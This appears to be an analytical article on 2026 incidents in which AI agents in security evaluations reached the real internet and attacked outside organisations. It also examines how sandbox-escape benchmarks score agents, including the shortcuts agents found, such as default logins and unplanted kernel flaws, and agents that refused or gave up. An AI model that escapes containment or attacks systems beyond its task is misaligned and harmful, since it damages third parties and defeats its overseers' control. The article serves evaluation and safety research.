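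The Next Web (2026) wrote that Kimi K3 had "escaped" and counted it among the models that had broken out of their sandboxes that summer, but the same article reports that a misconfiguration had left the connection open and that the model did not need to hack anything. The passage that Security Affairs quotes from Frontier's report describes only a model finding a website it could reach, not an escape.

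In a letter to Meta, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that Muse Spark 1.1 had "gained unauthorized internet access", which sounds as if the model achieved this itself. But Meta said in its statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model access. Blunt Rochester also wrote that the model hacked a third party, which matches what Meta said.

Other descriptions were more exact. PBS reported that Anthropic's models had "hacked" three organisations, as Anthropic had said, and did not claim that the models had escaped. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, wrote that Kimi K3 had exploited a sandbox misconfiguration and that the models in UK AISI's tests had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. CERT-EU's wording makes clear that the first case involved a gap in the sandbox and the second a breach of scope.

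### Is "misconfiguration" a full explanation?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular all blamed a misconfiguration for the incidents in Irregular's exercises. There is a good case that this explanation is sufficient. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and nobody has given a reason to doubt it. The prompt also misled the agents. An agent told that it has no internet access tends to treat whatever it can reach as part of the simulation, and designers of these exercises deliberately add realistic details.

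Irregular doesn't think the incident reveals much about the abilities or behaviour of any particular model, because the real domain lacked several common protections and most leading models could easily have exploited it. Models from several developers went wrong in the same scenario, which matters here because the environment is the obvious thing they had in common.

This seems right about ability. Because the connection was open, Opus 4.7's four runs don't show how good it is at escaping sandboxes.

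It is much weaker as a point about behaviour. An open connection explains how an agent was able to attack a real company but not why it did. Irregular says that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. Some of those models may never have noticed that they were online, so those runs are weak evidence of restraint, but the connection alone didn't determine what happened. If models from several developers make the same bad decision in the same environment, the models may also share a fault.

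In UK AISI's case, Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people while it was online with the evaluator's knowledge and approval, so this kind of conduct doesn't require an accidental connection. The comparison is limited because UK AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

On 31 August, Anthropic revised its account, writing that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, because those claims were based on what Claude had said it believed.

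In the later assessment, Anthropic tested those beliefs by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual pieces of output that the model had seen during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as signs of the real internet. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

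Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package, and altered what the model saw. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If a false belief that the internet was not real had been driving the model's behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour.

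Only an unambiguous statement that a host was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of replays it still looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder.

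Anthropic notes three limits of these experiments. The replays started partway through a run in which the model was already misbehaving, so it may have been continuing the pattern. Another model invented some of the responses from the outside world. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify the results, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the percentages.

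The setup explains more of Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model knew that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope might have prevented the attacks in those four runs, even with the connection open. Anthropic still calls the behaviour reckless because the model almost never questioned its assumption before attacking a system it believed was real.

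The internal research model looks worse now than it did in July. Anthropic then described the model's decision to stop as the behaviour it most wanted to see. It also noted that the pattern across the three models was consistent with newer ones behaving better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The model kept attacking in most of the later replays, which justified the warning and means its original decision to stop may have been luck.

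A simulated exercise that Anthropic built to resemble the incidents, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, provides better evidence of improvement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. All three faced the same environment, so the setup can't account for the difference. The exercise doesn't show how any of them would behave on the real internet, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

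In all of these incidents, the evaluators had told the agents to attack something and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and harness of its public product. An evaluator can fairly conclude from the incidents that some models will attack real systems when a hacking exercise goes wrong, but can infer little about how often a model would do so during ordinary work.

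### The cases side by side

The table lists OpenAI's escape and its message board case separately because the agents defeated a barrier only in the escape. It groups Meta's case with the other Irregular cases because Irregular says they share a cause.

| Case | Specified boundary | Enforced boundary | What the prompt told the agents | What the agents crossed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
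| OpenAI, internet access | No internet; packages through Artifactory only | Direct connections blocked, but Artifactory had an unknown flaw | To exploit a target program | The network restriction, then Hugging Face's defences | Escape, followed by out-of-scope attacks |
| OpenAI, message board | Agents isolated from one another in most tests | Separate sandboxes with a shared service that agents could write to | To solve their own tasks | The separation between runs | Open path |
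| Anthropic, in Irregular's exercises | No internet | Live connection | That this was a simulation with no internet; no limits on where to search | The intended network limit, then real organisations' defences | Open path, followed by attacks outside the exercise |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's exercises | No internet | Live connection | To find hidden information in a simulation with no internet | The intended network limit, then a real website's defences | Open path, followed by an attack outside the exercise |
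| Meta, in Irregular's exercises | No internet | Live connection | The target's name and internal addresses, if the scenario was the same | The intended network limit, then a third-party service's defences | Open path, followed by an attack outside the exercise |
| UK AISI | Internet allowed; the institute's own systems off limits | The same | Which networks to attack and some to avoid; no rules for using the internet | No sandbox boundary, only the scope of the task | Out-of-scope actions |
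| Kimi K3, tested by Frontier Security | No internet | Most websites blocked, GitHub reachable | To solve a security task | The intended network limit | Open path, used as a shortcut |

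## When a success shows the capability being tested

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents got online through a connection that somebody had left open, so their success is poor evidence that they could escape from a closed sandbox. Benchmark designers try to avoid this problem by planting one known weakness and closing every other way out. If the other ways out are all closed and the scoring works, a captured flag shows that the agent can use the planted weakness.

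### From skill to score

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions that a test of an AI agent has to meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the success signal appears if and only if the agent solved the task. Together they connect the skill to the score:

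agent has the capability ⇔ agent solves the task ⇔ scorer records a success

A shortcut breaks task validity because an agent can solve the task without the skill being tested. An impossible task also breaks it, because an agent with the skill still fails. Outcome validity breaks when the scorer accepts a failed attempt or rejects a successful one.

Both conditions often fail. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. It counts these as solved if the agent leaves the booking data unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and outscored one built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

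The case closest to escape testing is CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications. For one kind of attack, the scorer looked for a particular command in the database's log without checking that the command had run. Agents could pass by including the command anywhere in a request, and this failure of outcome validity inflated the success rate by about 33 percentage points. For another kind, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server, but the agent shared a network with that server and could contact it directly. Agents passed this test so consistently that Zhu and colleagues became suspicious. After they blocked direct connections, the success rate fell by 10%.

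Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns the two conditions into things a developer can check. For an escape test, the most useful items are probably these:

- clear out whatever earlier runs left behind
- keep the agent away from the answers
- freeze the environment when the benchmark is released
- run an automatic solver to show that the task is possible
- investigate odd results in pilot runs

Agents that succeed only on the hard tasks may have found a shortcut. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to a benchmark of scientific machine-learning tasks and reports that pilot runs exposed shortcuts that the benchmark's developers then closed.

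### How SandboxEscapeBench is built

Marchand and colleagues designed SandboxEscapeBench around the same two conditions. For each run, the harness starts a virtual machine, puts the flag in its file system and starts a container inside the machine. The agent's commands pass through the virtual machine into the container. The virtual machine itself has no planted weaknesses.

The 18 tasks cover three of the five layers in Jarkas and colleagues' survey. Eight of the tasks have no CVE, because the weakness is a setting or a privilege that the operator granted.

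| Layer | Tasks | Tasks without a CVE | What those tasks involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 4 | 1 | An account with excessive permissions |
| Engine and runtime | 8 | 6 | Privileged mode, a shared control socket, a shared host folder, three excessive capabilities |
| Host and kernel | 6 | 1 | A view of the host's processes |

A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 according to how long it would take a professional who knows container escapes. The easiest tasks should take under ten minutes and the hardest between one and two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently. No two ratings of the same task differed by more than two points, and overall agreement was good (0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The experts still disagreed on some tasks. For example, two rated the 2019 runc flaw a 3 and the third rated it a 5.

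The researchers wrote a reference solution for each task to show that it is possible. They also ran a version of the benchmark in which the model receives that solution, to test whether the environment and the harness work.

The harness accepts a submission only if it exactly matches the flag, which keeps a model's mistaken claims of success from raising its score. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 87% of the runs it failed and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run, so a scorer that relied on its claims would have rated it among the best.

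Marchand and colleagues write that this scoring "prevents reward hacking and ensures outcome validity". The claim about outcome validity is mostly right, but the claim about reward hacking is too strong, because an agent that takes a shortcut also submits the real flag.

Even outcome validity depends on the flag staying secret. A transcript in the paper shows the flag from one run, which is a short phrase instead of a random string. If the benchmark reuses that phrase, a model that has read the paper could submit it without leaving the container. The tasks are also public and the agent has internet access, so it could search for published solutions, as Kimi K3 did on another benchmark. UK AISI reduces this risk in its own evaluations by using a private set of tasks, but the published scores come from the 18 public tasks.

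### What the scores are made of

The researchers first tested nine models, with five runs planned for each task. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs (95% interval 40% to 60%) and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49% (39% to 59%). Both solved tasks at difficulties 1 and 2 almost every time. At difficulty 3, each succeeded in 40% of runs (26% to 56%), and the researchers report no successes at difficulties 4 and 5 in the main text. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of its runs overall.

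GPT-5 scored 0.50 overall, but according to the full results, it succeeded in at least four of its five runs on nine tasks and in none on the other nine, rather than about half the time on each. The interval treats each run as separate evidence, so it estimates how much the score might change on repeat runs of the same 18 tasks. It would be a poor guide to how GPT-5 would do on 18 new ones.

Grouping the results by difficulty also hides which tasks have a CVE, so the table below regroups the full results by whether the task has one. Some totals are below 40 or 50 because the results exclude interrupted runs.

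| Model | Successes on the 8 tasks without a CVE | Successes on the 10 tasks with a CVE | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 49 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 38 | 6 of 46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 40 | 22 of 50 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 of 40 | 19 of 50 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 37 of 37 | 22 of 50 | 0.68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 39 of 40 | 37 of 50 | 0.84 |

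GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were close to perfect at using access that the operator had granted, but they rarely exploited a documented flaw. All five of GPT-5's successes on tasks with a CVE came from Dirty Pipe, as did every success by either model at difficulty 3 that didn't rely on an excessive capability. The 40% success rate at difficulty 3 therefore came from exploiting one kernel flaw and using two privileges that nobody should have granted, so it doesn't measure the models' chances against a typical runtime or kernel flaw.

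This can happen even when every task correctly measures its own skill, because the average can still be used to support a claim about a skill that few of the successes involved. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent could escape a patched, carefully configured container, the column for tasks with a CVE is more relevant than the overall rate, though it still isn't quite the right evidence.

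The researchers added the later models in the table in an update soon after releasing the benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once and succeeded in 0.84 of its runs (0.76 to 0.91). Almost all of the improvement since Opus 4.5 is on documented flaws, because there was no room to improve on the rest. Some of the improvement may come from the test conditions, because the later models could process 40 times as much text per run.

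Mythos Preview succeeded in 13 of 15 runs at difficulty 5 but only 3 of 10 at difficulty 4. Experts set these ratings by estimating how long a task would take a human professional. Crashes complicate the comparison, but the results suggest that the ratings don't reliably predict how hard a task is for a model.

Marchand and colleagues used language models to scan transcripts for unusual behaviour, including solutions that differed from the reference. They did this only for the original nine models, so there is less evidence about how Mythos Preview got its flags. Its 76 flags are good evidence that it can get out of these containers, but weaker evidence that it used the planted weakness each time.

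### Three overall figures for one model

The paper gives Opus 4.5's overall success rate as 0.49 in the main text and 0.52 in the full results, and the update says that the model "succeeded on 56% of samples". These figures appear to be calculated differently. The full results list 44 successes for Opus 4.5, which is 0.49 of the 90 planned runs and 0.52 of the 84 runs included in those results. The model solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is 56%.

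Mythos Preview's 100% also counts tasks solved at least once, so the matching figure for Opus 4.5 is 56%. For individual runs, Mythos Preview scored 0.84 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.52. Comparing 100% with 0.49 would make the improvement look larger than it was on either measure.

The main text also reports no successes at difficulty 5, but the full results list two wins for Opus 4.5 in five runs on one task at that level. This disagreement is harder to explain. Opus 4.5 had found a shortcut on the same task during development, so the two wins may be shortcuts that the researchers left out of the text. The text may instead describe an earlier set of runs.

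### Four ways round the planted weakness

Two of the four shortcuts that Marchand and colleagues report were logins with default credentials. The container could reach the virtual machine over the network, and the researchers had overlooked a standard account on that machine. One model logged in with the account's default password, so the researchers turned off password logins. Another used the account's default login key, which is also public. The virtual machine software normally replaces this key with a unique one at startup, but a setting had prevented this, so the researchers removed the setting.

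The other two shortcuts used a second flaw in an old kernel. To plant a kernel flaw that developers fixed years ago, an evaluator has to install a kernel from before the fix, and that kernel also contains every other flaw fixed since. In one task, rated 5, a model ignored the planted flaw and escaped through a simpler one in a different part of the kernel, so the researchers rebuilt the kernel without that part.

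In the remaining case, Opus 4.5 identified the kernel version, checked whether a known flaw other than the planted one applied, and used that, even though a ready-made program for exploiting the planted flaw was in a folder it could read. If the scored runs also included that program, the task's rating of 5 may be too high even for an agent that takes the intended route, because the agent would only have to find the program and run it.

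This repair was less complete. The researchers removed one of the container's privileges but kept the kernel, so both flaws are still there. An evaluator who uses this task should read the transcript of a success before accepting that the agent exploited the planted flaw.

SandboxEscapeBench has a separate task, rated 3, for the flaw that Opus 4.5 used. In the published results, Opus 4.5 failed all five runs of that task. It could use the flaw in one container but not in the other, presumably because it had different things to work with in each. Each task therefore measures more than whether the model can exploit the flaw.

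In its announcement of the benchmark, UK AISI mentions one unintended escape path and concludes that gaps appear in container setups even when security-conscious teams design them. The set of 18 tasks had four such paths, which supports that conclusion more strongly than the announcement suggests. Most test environments get much less scrutiny than this one did.

### Is a shortcut a false positive?

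All four shortcuts met the benchmark's definition of an escape, and the scorer was right to accept the flags, so outcome validity held. If the evaluator claims only that the model can get out of this container, the result is a true positive.

If she claims instead that the model can exploit a difficulty 5 kernel flaw, the same run is a false positive. The agent may have used a flaw experts would rate 3, or a password anyone can look up. The task lacks validity for that claim because an agent without the rated skill could have solved it.

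One run can therefore be a true positive for one claim and a false positive for another, so evaluators have to decide which claim they are making before they count the run. Marchand and colleagues make both kinds of claim when they describe the benchmark as measuring a model's capacity to break out of sandboxes and also report success rates by difficulty. Shortcuts weaken the first claim only a little, but they seriously weaken the second.

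The two kinds of shortcut don't deserve equal credit, even as escapes. The agent's instructions are to find vulnerabilities in "the container runtime, configuration, or kernel". An agent that exploits a second kernel flaw has followed those instructions and broken the isolation under test. Logging in with a published password shows resourcefulness, but it is closer to using an open path.

An agent that escapes through a shortcut may still have the intended skill, since an agent that sees two ways out has no reason to choose the harder one. The evaluator can't tell whether it has the skill until she closes the shortcut and runs the test again.

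Repairing a shortcut helps a benchmark measure particular skills but makes it less representative of an ordinary, badly run server. Marchand and colleagues acknowledge this tension when they write that agents' search for any route to the goal complicates both benchmark validity and real-world containment.

The evaluator can keep both kinds of information by giving each run two scores, one for crossing the boundary and one for using the planted weakness. This requires somebody to read the transcripts of successful runs, which should be manageable because most successes in the original results took fewer than 25 messages.

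One of Marchand and colleagues' scans comes close to this. It flags runs in which the agent's approach differed from the reference solution, and it flagged runs by Claude models on a small set of tasks. The researchers call this "positive evidence of capability rather than a quality concern". That is fair if the agent found another way to use the planted weakness. If it used a different weakness, the task has the same problem the researchers fixed four times during development. The flag alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

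### Finding a weakness and using it

Marchand and colleagues reran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with a hint that named the type of weakness or its CVE, to separate finding a weakness from using it. Together with the version that supplies the reference solution, this gives three levels of help.

| What the agent receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| The goal and the flag's location | Find the weakness, work out how to use it, carry out the attack |
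| The same, plus the name of the weakness | Work out how to use it, carry out the attack |
| The same as the first row, plus a working solution | Carry out the attack |

An agent that succeeds only with the hint can use the weakness but has trouble finding it. An agent that fails even with the hint probably can't turn that knowledge into a working attack, at least in the time allowed. If an agent fails when given the solution, the evaluator should suspect a fault in the environment.

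In short runs, the hints helped both models a great deal, so finding the weakness seems to have been the main obstacle early on. In longer runs, the hints still helped Opus 4.5, roughly doubling its success rate on hard tasks, but GPT-5 did about as well without them.

Much of Opus 4.5's failure on hard tasks therefore came from not identifying the flaw, and it would be a more capable attacker than its headline score indicates if someone told it where to look. GPT-5's result has at least two explanations. It may have found the weaknesses by itself given enough time and then been unable to exploit them. Marchand and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 learned useful things about its environment by exploring freely, and that the hint made it narrow its search too early. If so, the difference between its scores with and without a hint combines the hint's benefit and its harm, and doesn't measure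 how hard the weaknesses were to find.

Because every planted weakness is documented, "finding" one only requires the agent to recognise a bad setting or match a software version to a flaw it has read about. An agent could do this well and still be very poor at discovering undocumented flaws. Hints also point the agent towards the planted weakness, so hinted runs probably contain fewer shortcuts, which makes their scores slightly less comparable with those from unhinted runs.

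### Why a high score can't condemn a hardened sandbox

None of the 18 tasks uses a correctly configured, fully updated container, so a model could solve all of them and still be unable to escape from such a container. Marchand and colleagues limit their main finding to what models can do "when vulnerabilities are added".

Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* is less careful. Edera sells a product that runs each container in its own small virtual machine, and its paper says that language models "escaped Docker 18 times". The paper actually shows that all 18 planted weaknesses are exploitable on Docker, which was true by design. Neither GPT-5 nor Opus 4.5 exploited more than ten of them.

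Edera then applied the 18 scenarios to its own product. It tested 14 on a live system and assessed the other four from the design. By its count, the product blocked 16 and reduced the danger of another. The remaining scenario worked because the operator had shared the host's files with the container and the product allowed this. Edera concludes that the escape rate would fall from about 50% to zero in a proper deployment, but it didn't measure that rate by running agents through the scenarios.

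Subject to those limits, the exercise shows that a score on this benchmark depends on both the model and the system it is tested on. An agent can't use a flaw in runc to escape a system that doesn't use runc. Edera's result also isn't evidence against the models' abilities, because the planted weaknesses were mostly absent or harmless in its product.

Evaluators have to test a hardened sandbox to learn about it. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by Arnaud Fanthomme of the security company Escape, describes a small test of this kind with newer models. His team built eleven containers, nine misconfigured and two hardened, and gave every agent the same prompt. Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers, while a Haiku model escaped from five of them. Only Opus 5.5 escaped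 from the ninth. No agent escaped from either hardened container.

The hardened containers act as negative controls, so they are useful even if the evaluator cares only about the misconfigured ones. An agent that captured a flag from a hardened container would have found either a new flaw or a leak in the test. None did, which makes it more likely that the successes elsewhere depended on the misconfigurations. The team also generated a new random flag for every run and kept the files containing the answers out of the agent's reach, which avoids two of the doubts about SandboxEscapeBench.

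The test is weak evidence about hardened containers in general. It had 63 runs, with a limit of $2 per attempt, and Opus 5 tried each hardened container three times. Help Net Security published it on behalf of a company that sells security products.

In a longer search, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 full privileges inside its product, provided documentation, and answered the model's questions. The model searched for days without finding a new way out. This is better evidence of containment than showing that the product blocks a list of old flaws, but it comes from the vendor's own account of one model attacking one product.

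*AgentEscapeBench* tests models' attacks on real sandbox technologies, including Docker, Firecracker and V8, and reports a result for each combination of model and sandbox. The agent develops its attack in one virtual machine, and the harness then runs the finished attack in a fresh one, so the agent gets no credit for a file or changed setting that existed only on the first machine. An attack could still succeed through an unintended weakness that both machines share.

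*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber used several previously unknown flaws to escape from a widely used kind of virtual machine running newly updated software. Planted weaknesses could not have shown that the model can escape through unknown flaws, a skill that SandboxEscapeBench leaves out.

Dinaburg counts three escapes, but one is doubtful by a strict standard. In that attempt, the model's attack crashed the host before it could read the flag, which SandboxEscapeBench would have scored as a failure. He had also started the agent on the host itself, with a login to the virtual machine, because he expected crashes. An agent in that position might read the flag without escaping. Dinaburg accepted this risk because he could inspect the final attack for cheating. The working attack is therefore the evidence of an escape in his test, and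 the flag adds very little.

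## When a failure shows that the capability is missing

Task validity, as Zhu and colleagues use the term, requires that agents without a skill don't get the flag and that agents with it do. An evaluator assumes the first when she takes a flag as proof of skill, and the second when she takes a failure as proof that the skill is missing. The second assumption is harder to defend, because a skilled agent can still fail if the task is broken, the agent declines to try, its run ends too early, it breaks the sandbox, or it is unlucky.

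### Tasks that nobody could solve

In the earlier example, an evaluator reported that ten models couldn't exploit a flaw that his own installation script had fixed. He would have noticed the problem if he had first run a known working attack through his harness.

When Marchand and colleagues give a model the reference solution to a SandboxEscapeBench task, the container, tools and scoring are the same as in a real test. A captured flag therefore shows that the planted weakness works and that the harness delivers commands and recognises the right answer. A successful attack by hand shows less, since the harness may cut off long commands or run them under a different user account.

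Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also recommends reference solutions and adds, as a rule of thumb, that a task is probably broken if the strongest models never solve it in many attempts. SandboxEscapeBench has an exception. On its two tasks rated 4 out of 5 for difficulty, twelve models failed all 117 of their runs in the full results. Claude Mythos Preview then solved both tasks, succeeding in 3 of its 10 runs. Deleting the tasks after the earlier failures would have removed two of the most informative ones, so a long run of failures is a reason to rerun the reference solution before deciding whether to remove a task.

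A reference solution proves only that one route works. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, has a correct solution for each task, yet OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct programs because they differ from the reference in details the instructions don't specify. Escape tests largely avoid this problem because the harness accepts the flag however the agent got it.

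A reference solution can also stop working when the environment changes, so the evaluator has to rerun it after each change. Marchand and colleagues closed one shortcut by removing a privilege from the container, and a fix like that can accidentally close the intended route too.

A task that worked before can still fail during a run. This happened in the 2026 incident in which, according to InfoQ (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its intended target from inside the container.

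### Agents that refuse or give up

Three of the nine models in SandboxEscapeBench refused some of the tasks. Marchand and colleagues had a language model read one transcript for each combination of model and task. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of 18 tasks at the outset, GPT-5-nano refused 2 of 18, and GPT-5-mini refused 1 of 17. The other six models at least started every task.

Refusals were more common later in a run. An automatic search of every message found refusal-like language in about 46% of GPT-5.2's runs, usually a statement that it would not continue without proof of authorisation. One GPT-5-mini run contained 100 such messages. But models often carried on after refusing and captured the flag.

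Giving up was more common still. The researchers counted an agent as disengaged if it stopped using its tools before its budget ran out.

| Model | Share of failures in which the agent gave up early |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |

The 92.3% is probably 12 of 13 failed transcripts, so it is less precise than it looks, but the pattern is still clear. GPT-5.2 often stopped after 20 to 30 commands and declared the task impossible or beyond its abilities, although the harness kept prompting it to continue.

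GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs on the benchmark, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened the newer model's skills as an agent. It may also have made less effort. In their appendix, they attribute a large fraction of the affected GPT models' failures to refusals, which favours the second explanation. The published scores can't separate the two, because a run that stops early doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

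Whether a refusal is a false negative depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If the evaluator wants to know what this version of the model will do when a user asks it to escape, a refusal is a valid result. But it's a poor guide to what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards or found a more persuasive prompt. Marchand and colleagues used a short prompt and made no special effort to overcome refusals, so their scores probably underestimate the skill of the GPT models that refused.

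Giving up is harder to classify. An agent may stop because it has run out of ideas, which is a lack of skill. An evaluator could test this by restarting the agent from where it stopped, with a hint. If the agent then succeeds, it had more ability than it had shown.

The timing of a refusal matters too. GPT-5.5 used refusal-like language in 35.6% of its runs, but mostly after its sandbox had stopped working and it had nothing left to refuse.

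### Runs that end too soon

The older Claude models almost never gave up. Marchand and colleagues call these models' failures "budget-bound, not motivation-bound" because nearly all the failed attempts ended at the limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

Success on the benchmark rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same pattern on the institute's private hacking tasks. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

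If an agent's success rate is still rising when its token budget runs out, the measured rate is a lower bound. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, at least four times SandboxEscapeBench's original limit. A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably solve tasks that take a person about 2 hours, and with 50 million they could solve tasks that take about 14 hours.

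A success rate that has levelled off is better, but not conclusive, evidence of a real limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, note that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can produce a plateau that has nothing to do with the model. In their data, none of the ten models tested on 71 hacking tasks had levelled off at 50 million tokens.

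The logarithmic pattern is also an average over very different tasks. On one SandboxEscapeBench task, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that the escape takes a minimum amount of work. An agent given too few tokens for that work would fail every time, even if it had the skill. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a model with no successes at, say, 100,000 tokens may still be able to exploit a weakness.

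UK AISI first reported the hardest tasks as unsolved, but Mythos Preview later solved them with a limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budget, so that the effect of a larger budget isn't mistaken for greater capability.

### When the agent breaks its own sandbox

In the longer runs, agents sometimes crashed the sandbox while attacking it and could then do nothing more. Marchand and colleagues searched the failed runs for signs of this and found that the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32.

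Crashes usually came early. In GPT-5.4 Pro's crashed runs, the median crash came 4% of the way through the transcript, leaving the agent with plenty of budget but no working sandbox for most of the run. Success on the hard tasks levelled off in these longer runs, and the researchers think crashes were largely responsible.

The result depends on how the evaluator counts crashed runs. Mythos Preview completed all 90 planned runs and captured 76 flags. Its success rate is 84% (76 of 90) if the evaluator counts the 14 crashes as failures, and 100% (76 of 76) if she leaves them out.

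| Model | Flags captured in 90 runs | Crashed failures | Success rate with crashes as failures | Success rate without crashed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76 | 14 | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 20 | 66% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 15 | 64% | 77% |

Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash ends the agent's ability to act and would attract attention. The first reason is stronger, since attracting attention matters little in a benchmark without monitoring. It also matters that the agents caused these crashes themselves. An attack is worse if it crashes the machine it is meant to take over, and a careful professional would try to avoid that.

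There are good arguments against scoring a crash as a plain failure. A crash ends one attempt, but operators often set crashed containers to restart automatically, and an attacker with many containers can try again in the next one. A crash may also mean that the agent had found the flaw and was close to exploiting it, in which case a plain failure score leaves out most of what the agent could do.

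Excluding crashed runs also introduces bias. Crashes tend to happen during difficult attacks on the kernel or the runtime, so excluding them removes a disproportionate number of hard attempts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a related problem on a coding benchmark, where strict memory limits killed containers in the middle of a task. When Anthropic raised the limits to three times the recommended amount, these errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the scores hardly changed because most of the agents whose containers had died would have failed anyway. This may be less true of SandboxEscapeBench, where the attack itself caused the crash.

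For Mythos Preview, 84% is the better estimate of how often a single attempt produces a flag. It is too low as an estimate of how often the model has the necessary skill, and 100% is probably too high. An evaluator who reports only one of these figures should at least give the number of crashes.

Crashes that the agent didn't cause are simpler to handle. Errors on OpenAI's servers interrupted 11 of GPT-5.4 Pro's runs. These interruptions aren't evidence about the model, so evaluators should repeat those runs or leave them out.

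### What a few failures can rule out

Even if the task works, the budget is ample, the sandbox survives and the agent tries hard but fails all five of its runs, it might still have succeeded on a sixth.

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The usual formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are no successes because it estimates the standard error from the observed rate. After five failures, that estimate is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that this formula generally gives intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred results. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. *How to Run Statistics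 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail results, and Marchand and colleagues use it.

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate for the true rate instead. If p is the candidate, n is the number of runs and p̂ is the observed rate, the 95% interval contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With no successes, p̂ is zero. Squaring both sides and dividing by p then gives a simple upper limit:

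p ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

If a model fails all n runs of a task, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 3.84/(n + 3.84). A model that fails five times out of five may therefore have a true success rate of up to about 43% on that task. With 25 failures in 25 runs, the limit is about 13%. Lowering it to 5% takes 73 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes about 380.

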